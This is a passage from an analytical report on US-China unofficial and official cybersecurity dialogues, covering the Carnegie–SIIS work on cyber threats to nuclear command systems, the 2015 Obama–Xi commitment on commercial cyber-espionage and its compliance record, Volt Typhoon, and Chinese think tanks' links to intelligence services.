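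The Belfer Center held its talks with the China Institute for International Strategic Studies (CIISS), a Beijing institute with military links. Their second working group met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in April 2019, according to the Belfer Center's *U.S.-China Cybersecurity Group Explores Mutual Interests, Goals*. Its 20 participants included former officials and military officers, academics, and technology company representatives. General Hao Yeli was among the Chinese participants. Harvard paid for the talks through its president's office and an internal fund.

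The participants worked through a hypothetical third-party attack on critical infrastructure, and each side discussed what its government and companies would do. As in the more successful of the 2011 CSIS–CICIR exercises, neither delegation had to treat the other as the attacker. Asking about companies was a useful addition because private firms run much of this infrastructure and may be the first to notice an attack. Neither of the center's accounts includes the answers, so an outsider can't tell whether either side would have contacted the other before retaliating.

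The rest of the agenda covered AI, theft of intellectual property, Huawei and supply chains, arms control, and the spread of malware over the dark web, a part of the internet that hides its users' identities. The organisers then chose malware as the area for a joint framework on stability in cyberspace. Voo's *Belfer Center Convenes U.S.-China Cyber Security Working Group* reports that the center's research director for the project was to begin designing the framework before a meeting in Shanghai in August, and that another meeting was planned for Cambridge in November. It is unclear whether the two sides completed the framework.

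### Carnegie and Shanghai on nuclear command systems

The Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies (SIIS) chose a narrow but difficult subject. *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Perkovich, Levite and colleagues, 2021) examines cyber threats to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). These are the systems that warn of an attack, support decisions about nuclear weapons and carry orders to the forces, together with the power supplies and other equipment they depend on.

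The danger is that an intruder's intentions are hard to read. Suppose that during a military crisis, Chinese technicians find American code in a network that supports China's nuclear forces. The code may be there only to gather intelligence, such as warning of a Chinese launch. But the same access may also let the United States disable the network, and the technicians can't easily tell which it intends. If Chinese leaders fear they are about to lose their ability to retaliate, they may feel pressure to escalate, or even to use nuclear weapons while they still can. American leaders could face the same pressure if the positions were reversed.

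An attack can also hit nuclear systems unintentionally. Some satellites and communication links serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so an attempt to blind the other side's conventional missiles might look like the start of a nuclear strike. Secrecy makes this worse because each government's cyber planners and NC3 operators work in separate compartments, and neither group fully understands the risks the other creates. A third party could also break in and pose as one of the two countries.

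Perkovich and colleagues think the problem is particularly bad between the United States and China. Washington accepts mutual vulnerability as a basis for policy with Russia but not with China, whose experts had pressed for that acceptance in the earlier nuclear dialogue. China also has a much smaller arsenal. Its officials therefore have more reason to read an intrusion as preparation for a disarming first strike.

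#### How they wrote the joint text

The two teams held working-group meetings in Washington and Beijing in 2017, a seminar in Shanghai in January 2018, and three more meetings in Beijing by November 2019. They also held more than ten online seminars. The American experts they consulted included Robert Schmidle, a retired general and former deputy commander of US Cyber Command. The Chinese experts included professors from the PLA's National Defense University and two researchers from the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons. Both teams also consulted current government experts.

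The participants used only public sources, which limited what they could say about actual systems but let them share their work with each other and with people without security clearances. After they finished the draft in English, both teams translated, revised and checked it word by word to produce matching English and Chinese texts. This effort seems worthwhile, given the trouble that the term "deterrence" had caused in the earlier nuclear dialogue. The Carnegie Corporation of New York helped fund the American side, and the China-United States Exchange Foundation supported SIIS.

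#### What they recommended

Their first proposal was that each country tighten control over its own operations. Before approving an intrusion, a government should consider its effects on foreign policy, what could go wrong technically, whether the operators are under proper command, what happens if the other side discovers it, and whether it is legal. A government could do all this alone and in secret. Perkovich and Levite (2021) stress in their Defense One article, *How Cyber Ops Increase the Risk of Accidental Nuclear War*, that neither country needs to wait for the other.

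The teams also discussed mutual restraint but disagreed about it. One option was a promise not to break into the core of the other side's NC3. The two governments could agree on a general description of the core or exchange lists of protected systems. Alternatively, each could keep its list secret and tell the other when it found an intruder, who would then be expected to leave. Chinese participants generally welcomed these ideas, but most of the American experts thought them inadvisable or impractical. Perkovich and colleagues say that intelligence from inside these systems is extremely valuable, which may be part of the reason.

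The positions were reversed on third parties. The Americans liked the idea that each government should take responsibility for hackers who act under its direction, work from its territory or use tools it developed. The Chinese doubted this was feasible in the current political climate. Each side seems to have preferred the promise that would have burdened the other more. The paper is more useful for including these disagreements, because they show officials where negotiations would probably get stuck.

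They suggested holding further talks through existing channels, including the hotline between the two defence ministries and the link between the national computer emergency response teams. They thought a lack of political will was a much bigger obstacle than the choice of forum. The South China Morning Post reported their warning that both countries underestimated the risk. There is no public evidence that either government changed its procedures as a result, though a government that tightened its secret oversight of cyber operations would have little reason to announce it.

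### What the narrow focus gained and left out

| Project | Subject | Main participants | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EastWest–Internet Society of China, 2011 | Spam | Network engineers and academics | Two recommendations, 46 practices, new industry contacts |
| EastWest–Internet Society of China, 2013 | Hacking | Experts under the same two leaders | Ten recommendations |
| Belfer–CIISS, 2019 | Third-party attack, then malware | Former officials and officers, companies, academics | Scenario exercise, plan for a joint framework |
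| Carnegie–SIIS, 2021 | Cyber threats to nuclear command | Security scholars, with military and technical advisers | Joint paper in two languages |

A narrow subject made it easier to invite people who knew it well. Unlike the CSIS–CICIR participants who discussed cyber-weapons, the spam team agreed on a definition and moved on to measures that its members' companies could try. The Carnegie and Shanghai teams kept working while official relations deteriorated. Carnegie's interim president, Thomas Carothers, writes that they found it simple to stay cooperative given what was at stake.

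The choice of participants also limited the solutions they considered. In the week of the London summit, iTnews' *Call for banks to blacklist spammers* described a separate study in which researchers bought about 100 products advertised by spam and traced the payments. Three banks handled 95 percent of the trade in the drugs, replica goods and software they examined. The researchers suggested that American banks refuse certain payments to such banks, which would remove much of the profit. None of the 46 practices deals with payments. The spam team included many people who ran email systems, and no bank was listed as a contributor.

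The Carnegie project also weakens the case for starting talks with an easy subject. Its participants began with one of the most secret subjects in either country and still produced a joint text. However, the Chinese team already had ties to Carnegie. Li Bin, one of its writers, had been a senior fellow there, and Tong Zhao, whom the team consulted, worked at Carnegie's centre in Beijing. Years of earlier contact may have built the trust that Rauscher and Zhou's teams were supposed to build by working on spam.

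Cooperation on spam was also a limited test of trust. Perkovich and colleagues write that Chinese officials want trust before they tackle concrete disputes, while American officials think trust comes from concrete actions, often involving self-restraint. The work on spam was concrete, and it could show that the two sides' engineers worked well together. But it didn't require either government to give up anything it valued, so it couldn't show how either would behave when restraint required a sacrifice.

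## Did unofficial talks lead to the 2015 cyber agreement?

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would steal company secrets through computer networks to benefit its own firms. By then, CSIS and CICIR had been discussing cybersecurity for almost six years, and other unofficial groups had worked on parts of the subject. These talks probably did little to bring about the promise, which the threat of American sanctions explains better. But some of the practical arrangements around the promise resemble ideas that experts had already discussed.

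### How the dispute reached the presidents

American officials complained privately to Beijing about commercial cyber-espionage for years, with no visible effect. In February 2013 the security company Mandiant published evidence that a PLA group, Unit 61398, had taken part in more than 100 intrusions across 20 sectors of the American economy. *Getting to Yes with China in Cyberspace*, the RAND study of the dispute (Harold, Libicki and Cevallos, 2016), describes this as the first public argument tracing such theft to the Chinese government. Chinese officials had often said that they could not police 600 million internet users, but that answer was much weaker if the hackers were soldiers.

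The two governments agreed that April to set up an official working group on cybersecurity. In June, Obama made hacking a main subject of his summit with Xi at the Sunnylands estate in California. Just before the summit, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, began releasing documents about American cyber-espionage, some of it against targets in China. The documents made it harder for Washington to persuade other countries that commercial espionage was a separate and worse offence. The working group first met in July but achieved little, and Chinese officials continued to deny that their government engaged in any cyber-espionage.

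In May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five PLA officers for hacking five companies and a trade union, the United Steelworkers. It had never before charged foreign officials with commercial cyber-espionage, according to *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by FireEye, the security company that had bought Mandiant. All the victims were either doing business with Chinese companies or opposing them in trade disputes. Harold and colleagues point out that the published charges contain few signs of stolen technology. For example, the officers allegedly took the solar-panel maker SolarWorld's cash-flow figures, its confidential correspondence with its lawyers about a trade case, and some manufacturing information.

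The prosecutors relied on a 1986 law that treats breaking into a company's computers the same as breaking into the Pentagon's. So the distinction Washington wanted Beijing to accept was diplomatic and did not exist in American criminal law. China responded to the indictments by suspending the working group, which never met again.

The pressure grew in 2015. In April Obama signed an executive order that let the government freeze the property of people and organisations behind serious cyberattacks. In June the government revealed that hackers had broken into the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps the records of federal employees. They obtained personal information on more than 22 million people, according to the Associated Press report *China, US hold talks to bridge cybersecurity differences* (Shih, 2016). Many people suspected China, but the White House did not publicly accuse it.

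That month's Strategic and Economic Dialogue, a large annual meeting of senior officials, produced 127 listed outcomes, none of them an agreement on cyberspace. But John Kerry, the secretary of state, said the two countries would work on a code of conduct, and his Chinese counterpart at the meeting, Yang Jiechi, called for an international one. China still insisted that the United States drop the indictments before the working group could resume. Segal (2015), in *Was There Progress on Cyber at the U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue?*, thought this demand might not be much of an obstacle, because officials were already discussing cyberspace on the sidelines of other meetings.

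At the end of August, the American press reported that the Obama administration was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies. On 16 September, the week before Xi was due in Washington, Obama called the alleged theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party's security chief, had already flown to the United States to discuss cyber issues, and the presidents announced their agreement on 25 September.

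### What the presidents promised

The commitments are not a treaty. The American version takes up four paragraphs of a fact sheet, the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), between military relations and counterterrorism. The two governments agreed to:

- answer each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity promptly, help investigate cybercrime and act against attacks coming from their own territory, as far as their national laws allowed;
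- refrain from conducting or knowingly supporting the theft of intellectual property and confidential business information through computer networks for commercial advantage;
- promote norms of state behaviour in cyberspace and create a group of senior experts to discuss them;
- hold a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime twice a year, with a hotline for problems that arose over requests for help.

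The espionage clause applies only to theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". Suppose a Chinese intelligence officer copies the design of a jet engine from an American manufacturer. He breaks the promise if he gives the design to a Chinese company that wants to sell engines, but not if he gives it to the air force. He may do the same things on the victim's network in both cases, and the victim is unlikely to find out where the design goes. FireEye often found groups stealing data, such as navigation technology, that could have served military or economic purposes.

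Washington needed the word "intent" because its own agencies sometimes spied on foreign companies. Before Snowden's leaks, the American position was that all US cyber-espionage served national security. Afterwards, officials claimed more narrowly that the United States did not pass what it learned to American corporations to help them compete. The clause covered most of the Chinese behaviour Washington objected to, without placing new limits on spying Washington considered legitimate. It did not cover the theft of the personnel records, which would count as ordinary espionage against a government.

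The line between commercial and national-security espionage was less natural for China, where the state and the economy are closely connected. Harold and colleagues add that the two governments disagree about what national security includes. Chinese hackers apparently broke into the New York Times after it reported on the wealth of the then prime minister's family. A party that fears popular anger about corruption may see such reporting as a security threat, but American officials do not accept that view. Still, Beijing could accept the agreement without embarrassment because it had never admitted to commercial cyber-espionage or officially defended it.

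The agreement contains no inspections, standard of proof or penalties, so neither side had a way to enforce the promise. The ministers could review how quickly and how well each country answered requests for help, but nobody was responsible for deciding whether a theft had broken the espionage clause. The long-running dispute about attribution would have made a stronger agreement difficult. Harold and colleagues found that the Americans wanted a process that would make China acknowledge cheating, while the Chinese feared an agreement that only the United States could police.

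The United States kept its power to impose cyber sanctions after the agreement. Obama extended the legal basis for them in March 2016, a step that *China-U.S. Relations in Cyberspace* (Gady, 2016) calls hardly a vote of confidence in the Chinese government.

### The official talks that followed

The ministerial dialogue first met in December 2015, close to the deadline the presidents had set. The second round took place in Beijing in June 2016. The US attorney general and secretary of homeland security cancelled their trips after a mass shooting in Orlando, so an undersecretary, Suzanne Spaulding, led the American side.

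According to the Department of Justice's *Second U.S.-China Cybercrime and Related Issues High Level Joint Dialogue* (2016), the governments had held a tabletop exercise in April and planned another. In this round, they agreed on procedures for the hotline, which they intended to test before September, and on regular exchanges of malware samples. They gave priority to commercial theft of intellectual property, online child pornography, terrorist use of technology, email fraud against businesses, and online firearms trafficking.

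Some of these were harder than they looked. Email fraud often relies on phishing, in which a message tricks someone into giving away a password or opening a harmful file. Most of the state-sponsored attacks that investigators had confidently traced to China also began with phishing, according to The Diplomat's *China-US Talks on Cybercrime* (2016). The countries also disagreed about what counts as terrorism, particularly in Xinjiang.

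The experts' group on norms first met in May 2016. The State Department called the meeting "fruitful", but the official summary of the ministers' talks the following month mentions only that they discussed it.

The ministers met again in December 2016, their third round in about a year, roughly as promised. In 2017 the Trump administration and China replaced the arrangement with a Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue. It met in Washington that October and reaffirmed the 2015 commitments, but it appears not to have met again.

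### The email contact point

The governments also needed an ordinary way to send each other requests for help. They took almost nine months to set up an email contact point, and some observers made fun of the delay when officials announced the contact point in June 2016. Spaulding told reporters that the Americans were "very pleased to have temporary email addresses" and were working on permanent ones.

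By January 2017 the two sides had used it to handle more than 2,000 incidents, according to Chinese participants in the tenth CSIS–CICIR round, whose account CFR published. The incidents mainly involved botnets, counterfeit websites and website vulnerabilities. If the count began in June, that is nine or ten a day, which sounds like a routine flow of technical reports, many of them probably short and similar, rather than arguments between two governments about espionage.

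The number calls for caution because it comes from one side, and "handled" may mean anything from opening a message to shutting down a botnet. It is also unclear how many reports each country sent or how quickly the other replied. Even so, the number is better evidence of a working channel than most of the unofficial dialogues can offer. A technician who finds an American server controlling infected Chinese computers needs someone to contact, and the contact point seems to have provided that.

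This doesn't show that either government would have used the channel in a crisis. Asking about an attack on a power station might amount to accusing someone in the other government, while reporting a counterfeit website does not. The separate hotline was meant for more serious problems, but there is no public record of its use for one. Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to create a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The nine months are relevant to that plan because the earlier agreement between presidents did not quickly produce even permanent email addresses.

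### Was it pressure or preparation?

The timing suggests that American pressure, more than the unofficial talks, led to the agreement. The CSIS–CICIR dialogue had gone through nine rounds without the Chinese participants conceding anything on commercial espionage. Within about four weeks of the reports on sanctions, Xi accepted the distinction the Americans had been asking for.

The best evidence on Chinese thinking before the summit comes from Harold and colleagues, who interviewed more than 30 officials, military officers and scholars in Beijing in May 2015. Many were angry about the indictments. One senior interviewee said the United States should kneel and beg forgiveness, as the West German chancellor Willy Brandt had knelt in Warsaw. But when the Americans explained why they objected to commercial espionage, most interviewees did not argue, and only one flatly denied that China did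 it. Another senior interviewee thought spying for national security was worse than commercial espionage.

The interviewees could hardly name anything specific that China wanted in return for a promise to stop commercial espionage. Some asked for more trust or less criticism. Others mentioned America's role in running the internet, or restrictions on the telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE. They showed little interest in trading limits on Chinese commercial espionage for limits on American spying, even after Snowden. This makes it less likely that the agreement grew out of a bargain experts had worked out in advance. Harold and colleagues saw no evidence after the summit that the United States had made a concession in exchange.

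Harold and colleagues' study was nearly in print when the presidents announced the agreement, so they added a postscript on China's possible reasons for agreeing, several of which could be true at once. Sanctions would have come at a bad time, because the Shanghai stock market had fallen sharply that summer and China's economy depended more on exports to the United States than the US economy did on exports to China. China's leaders may also have decided that hacking was putting the whole relationship at risk. Stolen secrets may have been less valuable than Beijing had hoped, or Xi may have wanted more authority over hackers who worked for themselves on the side. He may also have agreed because he expected to change very little.

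The agreement surprised Harold and colleagues, which counts against the idea that unofficial talks prepared it. Between them, the study's two main investigators had attended all nine CSIS–CICIR rounds, and they had spent part of that spring interviewing people in Beijing on this subject. They were the Americans most likely to notice if Chinese participants had been using the dialogue to prepare a concession. In hindsight, they thought it might have been a clue that their interviewees had offered no real defence of commercial espionage.

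The 2015 text also matches the earlier unofficial work poorly on the most important points. The table compares it with what is known of the 2012 joint paper and the CSIS–CICIR meeting held that June.

| Subject | CSIS–CICIR dialogue by mid-2012 | Presidents' commitments in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial espionage | No agreement | Neither government will conduct or knowingly support it |
| Cyber-weapons | Shared interest in restricting their use | None |
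| Norms | A shared aim, but a dispute over China's draft code | Support for a UN report, new experts' group |
| Cybercrime | A possible area for cooperation | Help with investigations, ministerial dialogue |
| Crisis contact | A recognised need | Hotline for problems with requests for help |
| Supply chains and internet governance | Unresolved | None |

The two columns overlap on crime, norms and contact points. Official talks usually covered these subjects too, so the overlap is weak evidence that the unofficial talks shaped the agreement. A closer source for some of the wording is the UN expert group's July 2015 report, which the two presidents welcomed. It asks states not to "conduct or knowingly support" attacks on critical infrastructure, and to respond to appropriate requests to mitigate malicious activity coming from their territory. The September commitments use very similar phrases.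 Any influence from the CSIS–CICIR dialogue on this wording would have been indirect, through Lewis's work for the UN group.

A stronger link is the form of the new talks. In May 2015, several people whom Harold and colleagues interviewed at Chinese think tanks linked to the government or military suggested starting an official dialogue under another name and in another forum. China could then talk without appearing to give way over the indictments. Four months later, the two governments created the ministerial dialogue and left the working group suspended. The interviewees may have thought of this themselves, but they were more likely describing something they knew Beijing would accept. Even that would have been useful to an American negotiator, because Chinese officials were mainly saying that talks were impossible until the indictments were withdrawn.

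Unofficial talks may also have helped Chinese specialists understand which kind of espionage bothered the Americans and why. But American officials had been explaining this in official meetings since at least 2013, and they could also threaten sanctions. The agreement seems much more likely to have happened without the CSIS–CICIR talks than without that threat.

### Did the hacking stop?

In June 2016, FireEye published the most detailed early attempt to count intrusions by groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese interests. It reviewed 72 such groups and counted a compromise whenever one of them entered a victim's network from outside. Using its own investigations and data from customers' networks, it identified 262 compromises since early 2013, including 182 at organisations in the United States and 80 at organisations in 25 other countries and territories.

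FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reported that FireEye recorded more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016. The monthly figures add up to more than 262, presumably because an intrusion lasting several months counts in each. A Reuters story in Fortune, *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), put the decline at 90 percent in two years and reported that security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its promise.

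But the decline started in earnest in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. Activity fell further shortly before Xi's visit, possibly because Beijing wanted to avoid bad publicity. FireEye concluded that the agreement was part of a longer change, which it attributed to Xi's military and political reforms, public exposure of Chinese hacking and American pressure.

The decline's starting date fits the May 2014 indictments fairly well. If they caused it, American pressure began to work long before anyone reported on sanctions. Xi's anti-corruption campaign is another plausible cause, since it made using state resources for private jobs riskier for soldiers and officials. His reorganisation of the military's cyber forces explains the start of the decline less well, because the main changes came at the end of 2015.

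Counting intrusions is an imperfect way to measure compliance. FireEye's total includes political and military espionage, which the agreement allowed. It also leaves out any intrusion that FireEye failed to detect, and Gady writes that Chinese hackers had become more careful about covering their tracks. The intrusions a company can detect also depend on who its customers are. Shih reported that, at the time of the June 2016 talks, American officials had not conclusively determined that the agreement had reduced hacking against US companies.

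Some hacking continued after the agreement. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. One group collected data on navigation software at an American technology company, apparently to take it out of the network. Three others entered the networks of four companies in or supplying the semiconductor industry, although FireEye did not see them take anything. These cases look suspicious, but nobody could be certain that they broke the agreement without knowing who would have received the data.

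China also showed signs of cooperating. Harold and colleagues cite press reports from October 2015 that China had arrested some of its own hackers at American request. They also mention reports that the PLA was doing less commercial spying and that the Ministry of State Security might be taking over some of that work.

By 2018 the US government had decided that China was breaking its promise. That March the US Trade Representative published a report accusing the Chinese government of continuing to support intrusions into American companies' networks. In December the Justice Department charged two Chinese men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong. It said they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security, broken into companies that manage computer systems for other businesses, and used that access to steal from the clients. Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general, said this violated the 2015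 commitment.

The trade report was part of the administration's case for tariffs, which gave the administration a reason to emphasise Chinese misconduct, and the charges never went to trial. Neither is a neutral finding, and the agreement provided no way to get one. But together with the early reports about the Ministry of State Security, the trade report and the charges suggest that China may have reduced its most conspicuous hacking for a few years and moved part of the rest to more careful hackers. An agreement reached largely under pressure may not last when the pressure changes. By 2018 Washington was imposing tariffs on China for many reasons, so Beijing could not expect to have them lifted just by limiting its hacking.

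### From company secrets to infrastructure

The main American complaint has since changed. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that US officials link to the Chinese government, has broken into the networks of ports, water utilities, airports and other infrastructure. American officials fear it is preparing to disrupt this infrastructure in a conflict. The espionage clause does not apply, because the group does not seem to be trying to steal secrets for companies.

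In 2015, Harold and colleagues asked their interviewees about a promise by the United States and China not to attack, or even spy on, each other's critical infrastructure. Many were receptive but worried that China was weak at attributing attacks. Harold and colleagues suggested that the United States might help China improve in return for a Chinese commitment to investigate and perhaps prosecute intrusions. The presidents did not adopt this proposal and only welcomed the UN report, which included a broader, non-binding norm against damaging infrastructure.

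American officials have since raised the matter directly with China. Nathaniel Fick, then the State Department's ambassador for cyberspace, said he and the secretary of state discussed Volt Typhoon in Beijing in April 2024, according to The Record's *Volt Typhoon operation came up 'directly' in US-China talks, ambassador says*. That December the two governments held a half-day meeting in Geneva, which the Wall Street Journal revealed in 2025. Chinese officials there linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. This startled the Americans, because Chinese officials had usually blamed criminals or said the Americans were imagining the intrusions, according to the Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*.

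Accounts differ on how much the Chinese admitted. SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure* describes their remarks as a confirmation, but SOFX's *China Hints at Role in US Cyberattacks During Secret Meeting* (2025) reports that Wang Lei, the foreign ministry official who led the Chinese delegation, did not directly admit anything. Taiwan News quotes a former US official familiar with the meeting as saying that the American delegation took the remarks as a "tacit admission". The more cautious version is probably right, since it is closer to that official's account.

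Serving officials delivered this message in a closed official meeting, although people often expect deniable messages of this sort to come through unofficial talks. It went further than anything on espionage in the published accounts of the CSIS–CICIR dialogue. Wang could speak with some authority about why China might hold American infrastructure at risk. If a think-tank scholar had said the same thing, the Americans would have wondered whether he actually knew.

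The presidents have also become more open about the subject. After meeting Xi in Beijing in May 2026, Trump told reporters that they had discussed cyberattacks and spying. "We spy like hell on them too," he said, according to Nextgov's *Trump says he and Xi discussed cyberattacks and spying between US, China* (2026). Defense One ran the same story as *Trump says he and Xi talked US, Chinese cyberattacks, spying* (2026), with a subheading suggesting that Xi had tacitly confirmed what lower officials deny. Trump's own words support a weaker reading, because he said Xi had talked about American attacks on China.

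The leaders spoke frankly but made no new commitment. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* found little sign of progress on the main disputes over AI and cybersecurity. In *Cyber Redlines and China*, published as the summit began, Vish (2026) argued that removing Chinese hackers from American infrastructure should start with the two presidents but could not end with them. In January 2026, British and Chinese security officials set up a forum to discuss cyberattacks and deterrence in private, according to Bloomberg's *UK and China Set Up Forum on Cyberattacks to Lower Tensions* (2026). The forum is something like the 2013 working group.

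## How close are the Chinese institutes to the security services?

CICIR, which co-organised the main cyber dialogue, is almost certainly a bureau of the Ministry of State Security (MSS). Of the other Chinese partners, one and probably two have links to military intelligence, and several have no known intelligence role. The state supervises all of them in some way.

### Who supervises a Chinese institute

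The American political scientist David Shambaugh wrote in *China's International Relations Think Tanks* (2002) that China had no truly independent institute of international relations, though many claimed to be independent. Each answered to a government ministry, a Communist Party department or a PLA department, except possibly one that earned so much from consulting that it may have been able to run itself. China copied this arrangement from the Soviet Union, where each institute worked for the ministry above it. Some institutes also needed permission to meet foreigners, which CICIR received in 1980.

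American think tanks often take government money and hire former officials, but they don't need a ministry to sponsor them. In China, even private institutes must register with the Ministry of Civil Affairs, according to *Whispering advice roaring praises* (2024), a report by MERICS, a German research institute on China. MERICS found that these institutes have the least direct influence on policy, while those inside party and government bodies have the most and work under the tightest control.

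An institute supervised by the state does not necessarily do intelligence work. SIIS, Carnegie's partner in Shanghai, got most of its money from the city government. Shambaugh found its researchers more candid than their colleagues in Beijing and more willing to depart from the official line. He wrote before Xi Jinping came to power, and according to MERICS there has been less room for debate since then.

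The table gives the closest documented tie for each partner.

| Chinese institute | Closest known tie | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| CICIR | Ministry of State Security | Strong, including Chinese publications |
| CIISS | Military intelligence | Good, but mostly from 2002 |
| China Foundation for International & Strategic Studies | Military intelligence | Fair, and depends on matching two similar names |
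| SIIS | Shanghai city government | Good, but from 2002 |
| CACDA | No intelligence tie documented | Thin |
| Internet Society of China | National computer emergency response team | Good for one leading member, thin for the society |
| Tsinghua University's security centre | The university and its Party committee | Good, from its own website |

### The evidence on CICIR

CICIR grew out of the Communist Party's wartime intelligence work. Shambaugh writes that the MSS took over its administration and budget in the early 1980s. In 1999 the leadership moved CICIR back under the Party's Central Committee, but the ministry still provided most of its funding.

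Chinese media rarely mention CICIR's connection to the Ministry of State Security (MSS). Analysts at the Open Source Center, a US government office that monitored foreign media, found one exception, which they described in *Profile of MSS-Affiliated PRC Foreign Policy Think Tank CICIR* (2011). In 2009 a journal published by Xinhua, the official news agency, called CICIR "subordinate" to the MSS. This is much better evidence than the Hong Kong magazine stories the analysts also collected, since they thought one of the magazines tended to sensationalise. They also noted that Geng Huichang, CICIR's president from 1990 to 1993, became Minister of State Security in 2007, but they found no other senior official who had worked at both. The profile drew only on media reports, so it is not a summary of secret American intelligence.

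The best documentation comes from Joske and Jeon (2025), in *Redesigning state security*, a peer-reviewed study of the ministry's structure. They conclude that CICIR is the ministry's Research Bureau, numbered the 8th Bureau in the 1980s and the 11th from the 1990s until a reorganisation in 2018. Their evidence includes:

- a 1994 Xinhua bibliography that names the MSS 11th Bureau as the producer of a CICIR journal;
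- a memoir in which a man known publicly as a CICIR researcher appears as an official of the 8th Bureau;
- a 2013 photograph of a CICIR vice president speaking in front of a partly hidden sign that gives his title as deputy chief of "a ministry's research bureau".

Different people produced these sources for different purposes, so a shared mistake is unlikely. The change of number also helps explain why the Hong Kong magazines disagreed about whether CICIR was the 8th Bureau.

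The roles of individual CICIR researchers are less clear. The institute had about 380 staff in 2011, and much of its visible work was ordinary analysis of published material, mostly about the United States. A researcher at a dialogue might be a career intelligence officer or simply a scholar paid by the ministry, and American participants usually couldn't tell which.

CSIS, the American partner, says openly on its translation website that CICIR is a top think tank under the MSS. According to The Washington Times (2011), more than 100 leaked US embassy cables mentioned CICIR, often quoting its experts as "academics", but not all the cables noted its link to the ministry.

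### The other partners

CIISS, the Belfer Center's partner, has ties to the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Shambaugh calls it entirely a military organ and connects it to the Second Department of the PLA's General Staff, which handled intelligence. Gill and Mulvenon (2002), in *Chinese Military-Related Think Tanks and Research Institutions*, say the PLA's institutes mix intelligence, exchange and research. This scholarship is a better guide to who backs CIISS than the On Think Tanks directory, which lists it as a "non-governmental academic group", though that may be its formal status. The PLA replaced its General Staff Department in 2016, so the chain of command has changed since Shambaugh described it.

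There is probably a second military link. In October 2025, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations held its fifteenth annual security dialogue with the China Foundation for International & Strategic Studies, with cybersecurity on the agenda. The foundation appears to be the body Shambaugh calls the Foundation for International Strategic Studies. It presented itself as independent and non-profit, but he found that it had strong ties to the Second Department and that many of its staff were serving colonels.

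No comparable evidence connects CACDA, NTI's partner on biosecurity, to an intelligence service. Shambaugh's survey does not cover it, and Joske and Jeon do not name it among the ministry's fronts. As a national arms control body, it very likely has some official supervision. It also brings in experts from other institutions, so an American would learn more by checking each participant's employer than by studying CACDA.

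The Internet Society of China's best-documented security tie is through its team leader, Zhou Yonglin, who worked at the national computer emergency response team. His job put him close to the state's network defenders, but it doesn't make the society an intelligence front. Some suspicion is reasonable, because the MSS has operated through at least one technical body. Joske and Jeon report that an MSS bureau ran a national centre for evaluating the security of information technology.

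University centres are harder to classify. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University lists among its members the director of the university's Party committee office and Yao Yunzhu, the retired general who took part in the nuclear talks. Another member, Yan Xuetong, used to work at CICIR. These connections show that people move between universities, the army and the institutes, as they do in Washington. According to Joske and Jeon, the MSS also works with security offices on Chinese campuses, but they describe this as protection against foreign spying. This does not show that the ministry runs the research centres.

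### The case against such partners

Critics say these institutes collect information, try to shape what foreigners think, and may help find people to recruit as spies.

The first charge is well supported. Shambaugh writes that many think-tank staff regularly pass information from foreign visitors into the system. The day after he gave a talk at a Xinhua research centre, he visited a military-linked institute where the staff already had a full typed transcript of it, stamped for internal use with an instruction to protect it carefully. CICIR also prepares biographies of foreign leaders whom Chinese leaders are about to meet.

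Visitors talk because they want their hosts to listen, and an analyst can learn a lot without stealing any secrets by comparing what many visitors say over several years. The risk is greater in talks on cybersecurity because the MSS itself conducts cyber-espionage. An American who explains how investigators traced an intrusion may help future intruders avoid detection.

There is also good evidence of attempts to shape opinion, though it comes largely from one researcher, Alex Joske. He told The Diplomat (*'Spies and Lies'*, 2023) that an MSS bureau had run the China Reform Forum since its founding. This Beijing think tank presented itself as reform-minded and close to the leadership. In the early 2000s it promoted the idea of China's "peaceful rise". Joske considers this a deliberate effort to make American policymakers less wary.

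Law professor Julian Ku reviewed Joske's book in *How China's Spies Fooled an America That Wanted to be Fooled* (2023). He accepts that the MSS penetrated these exchanges but doubts that it changed American policy much. China was behaving fairly cautiously in those years, and the United States, at war in Iraq and Afghanistan, had its own reasons to want calm relations. Ku thinks the United States would probably have reached the same view without the MSS. This seems right, although an influence operation can still matter even if it only delays a change of mind by a year or two.

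Joske and Jeon assign the China Reform Forum to a bureau that ran foreign operations and CICIR to the one that did research. But a Hamiltonian Journal review of Joske's book lists both as fronts that the ministry used to influence Western elites and recruit agents. The evidence that CICIR belongs to the ministry is therefore stronger than the evidence that it has served as cover for recruitment.

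### What the Mallory case shows

Kevin Mallory was a former CIA officer whose consulting business was doing badly. According to *China's Spies Are on the Offensive*, he received a LinkedIn message from someone who said he recruited for a Chinese think tank interested in Mallory's knowledge of foreign policy. Mallory then spoke by phone with a man who used the name Michael Yang, and met him in Shanghai in March and April 2017.

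Mallory later told the FBI that his contact claimed to work for the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Virginia Man Arrested and Charged With Espionage* adds that the FBI had assessed since at least 2014 that Chinese intelligence officers used the academy's name as cover.

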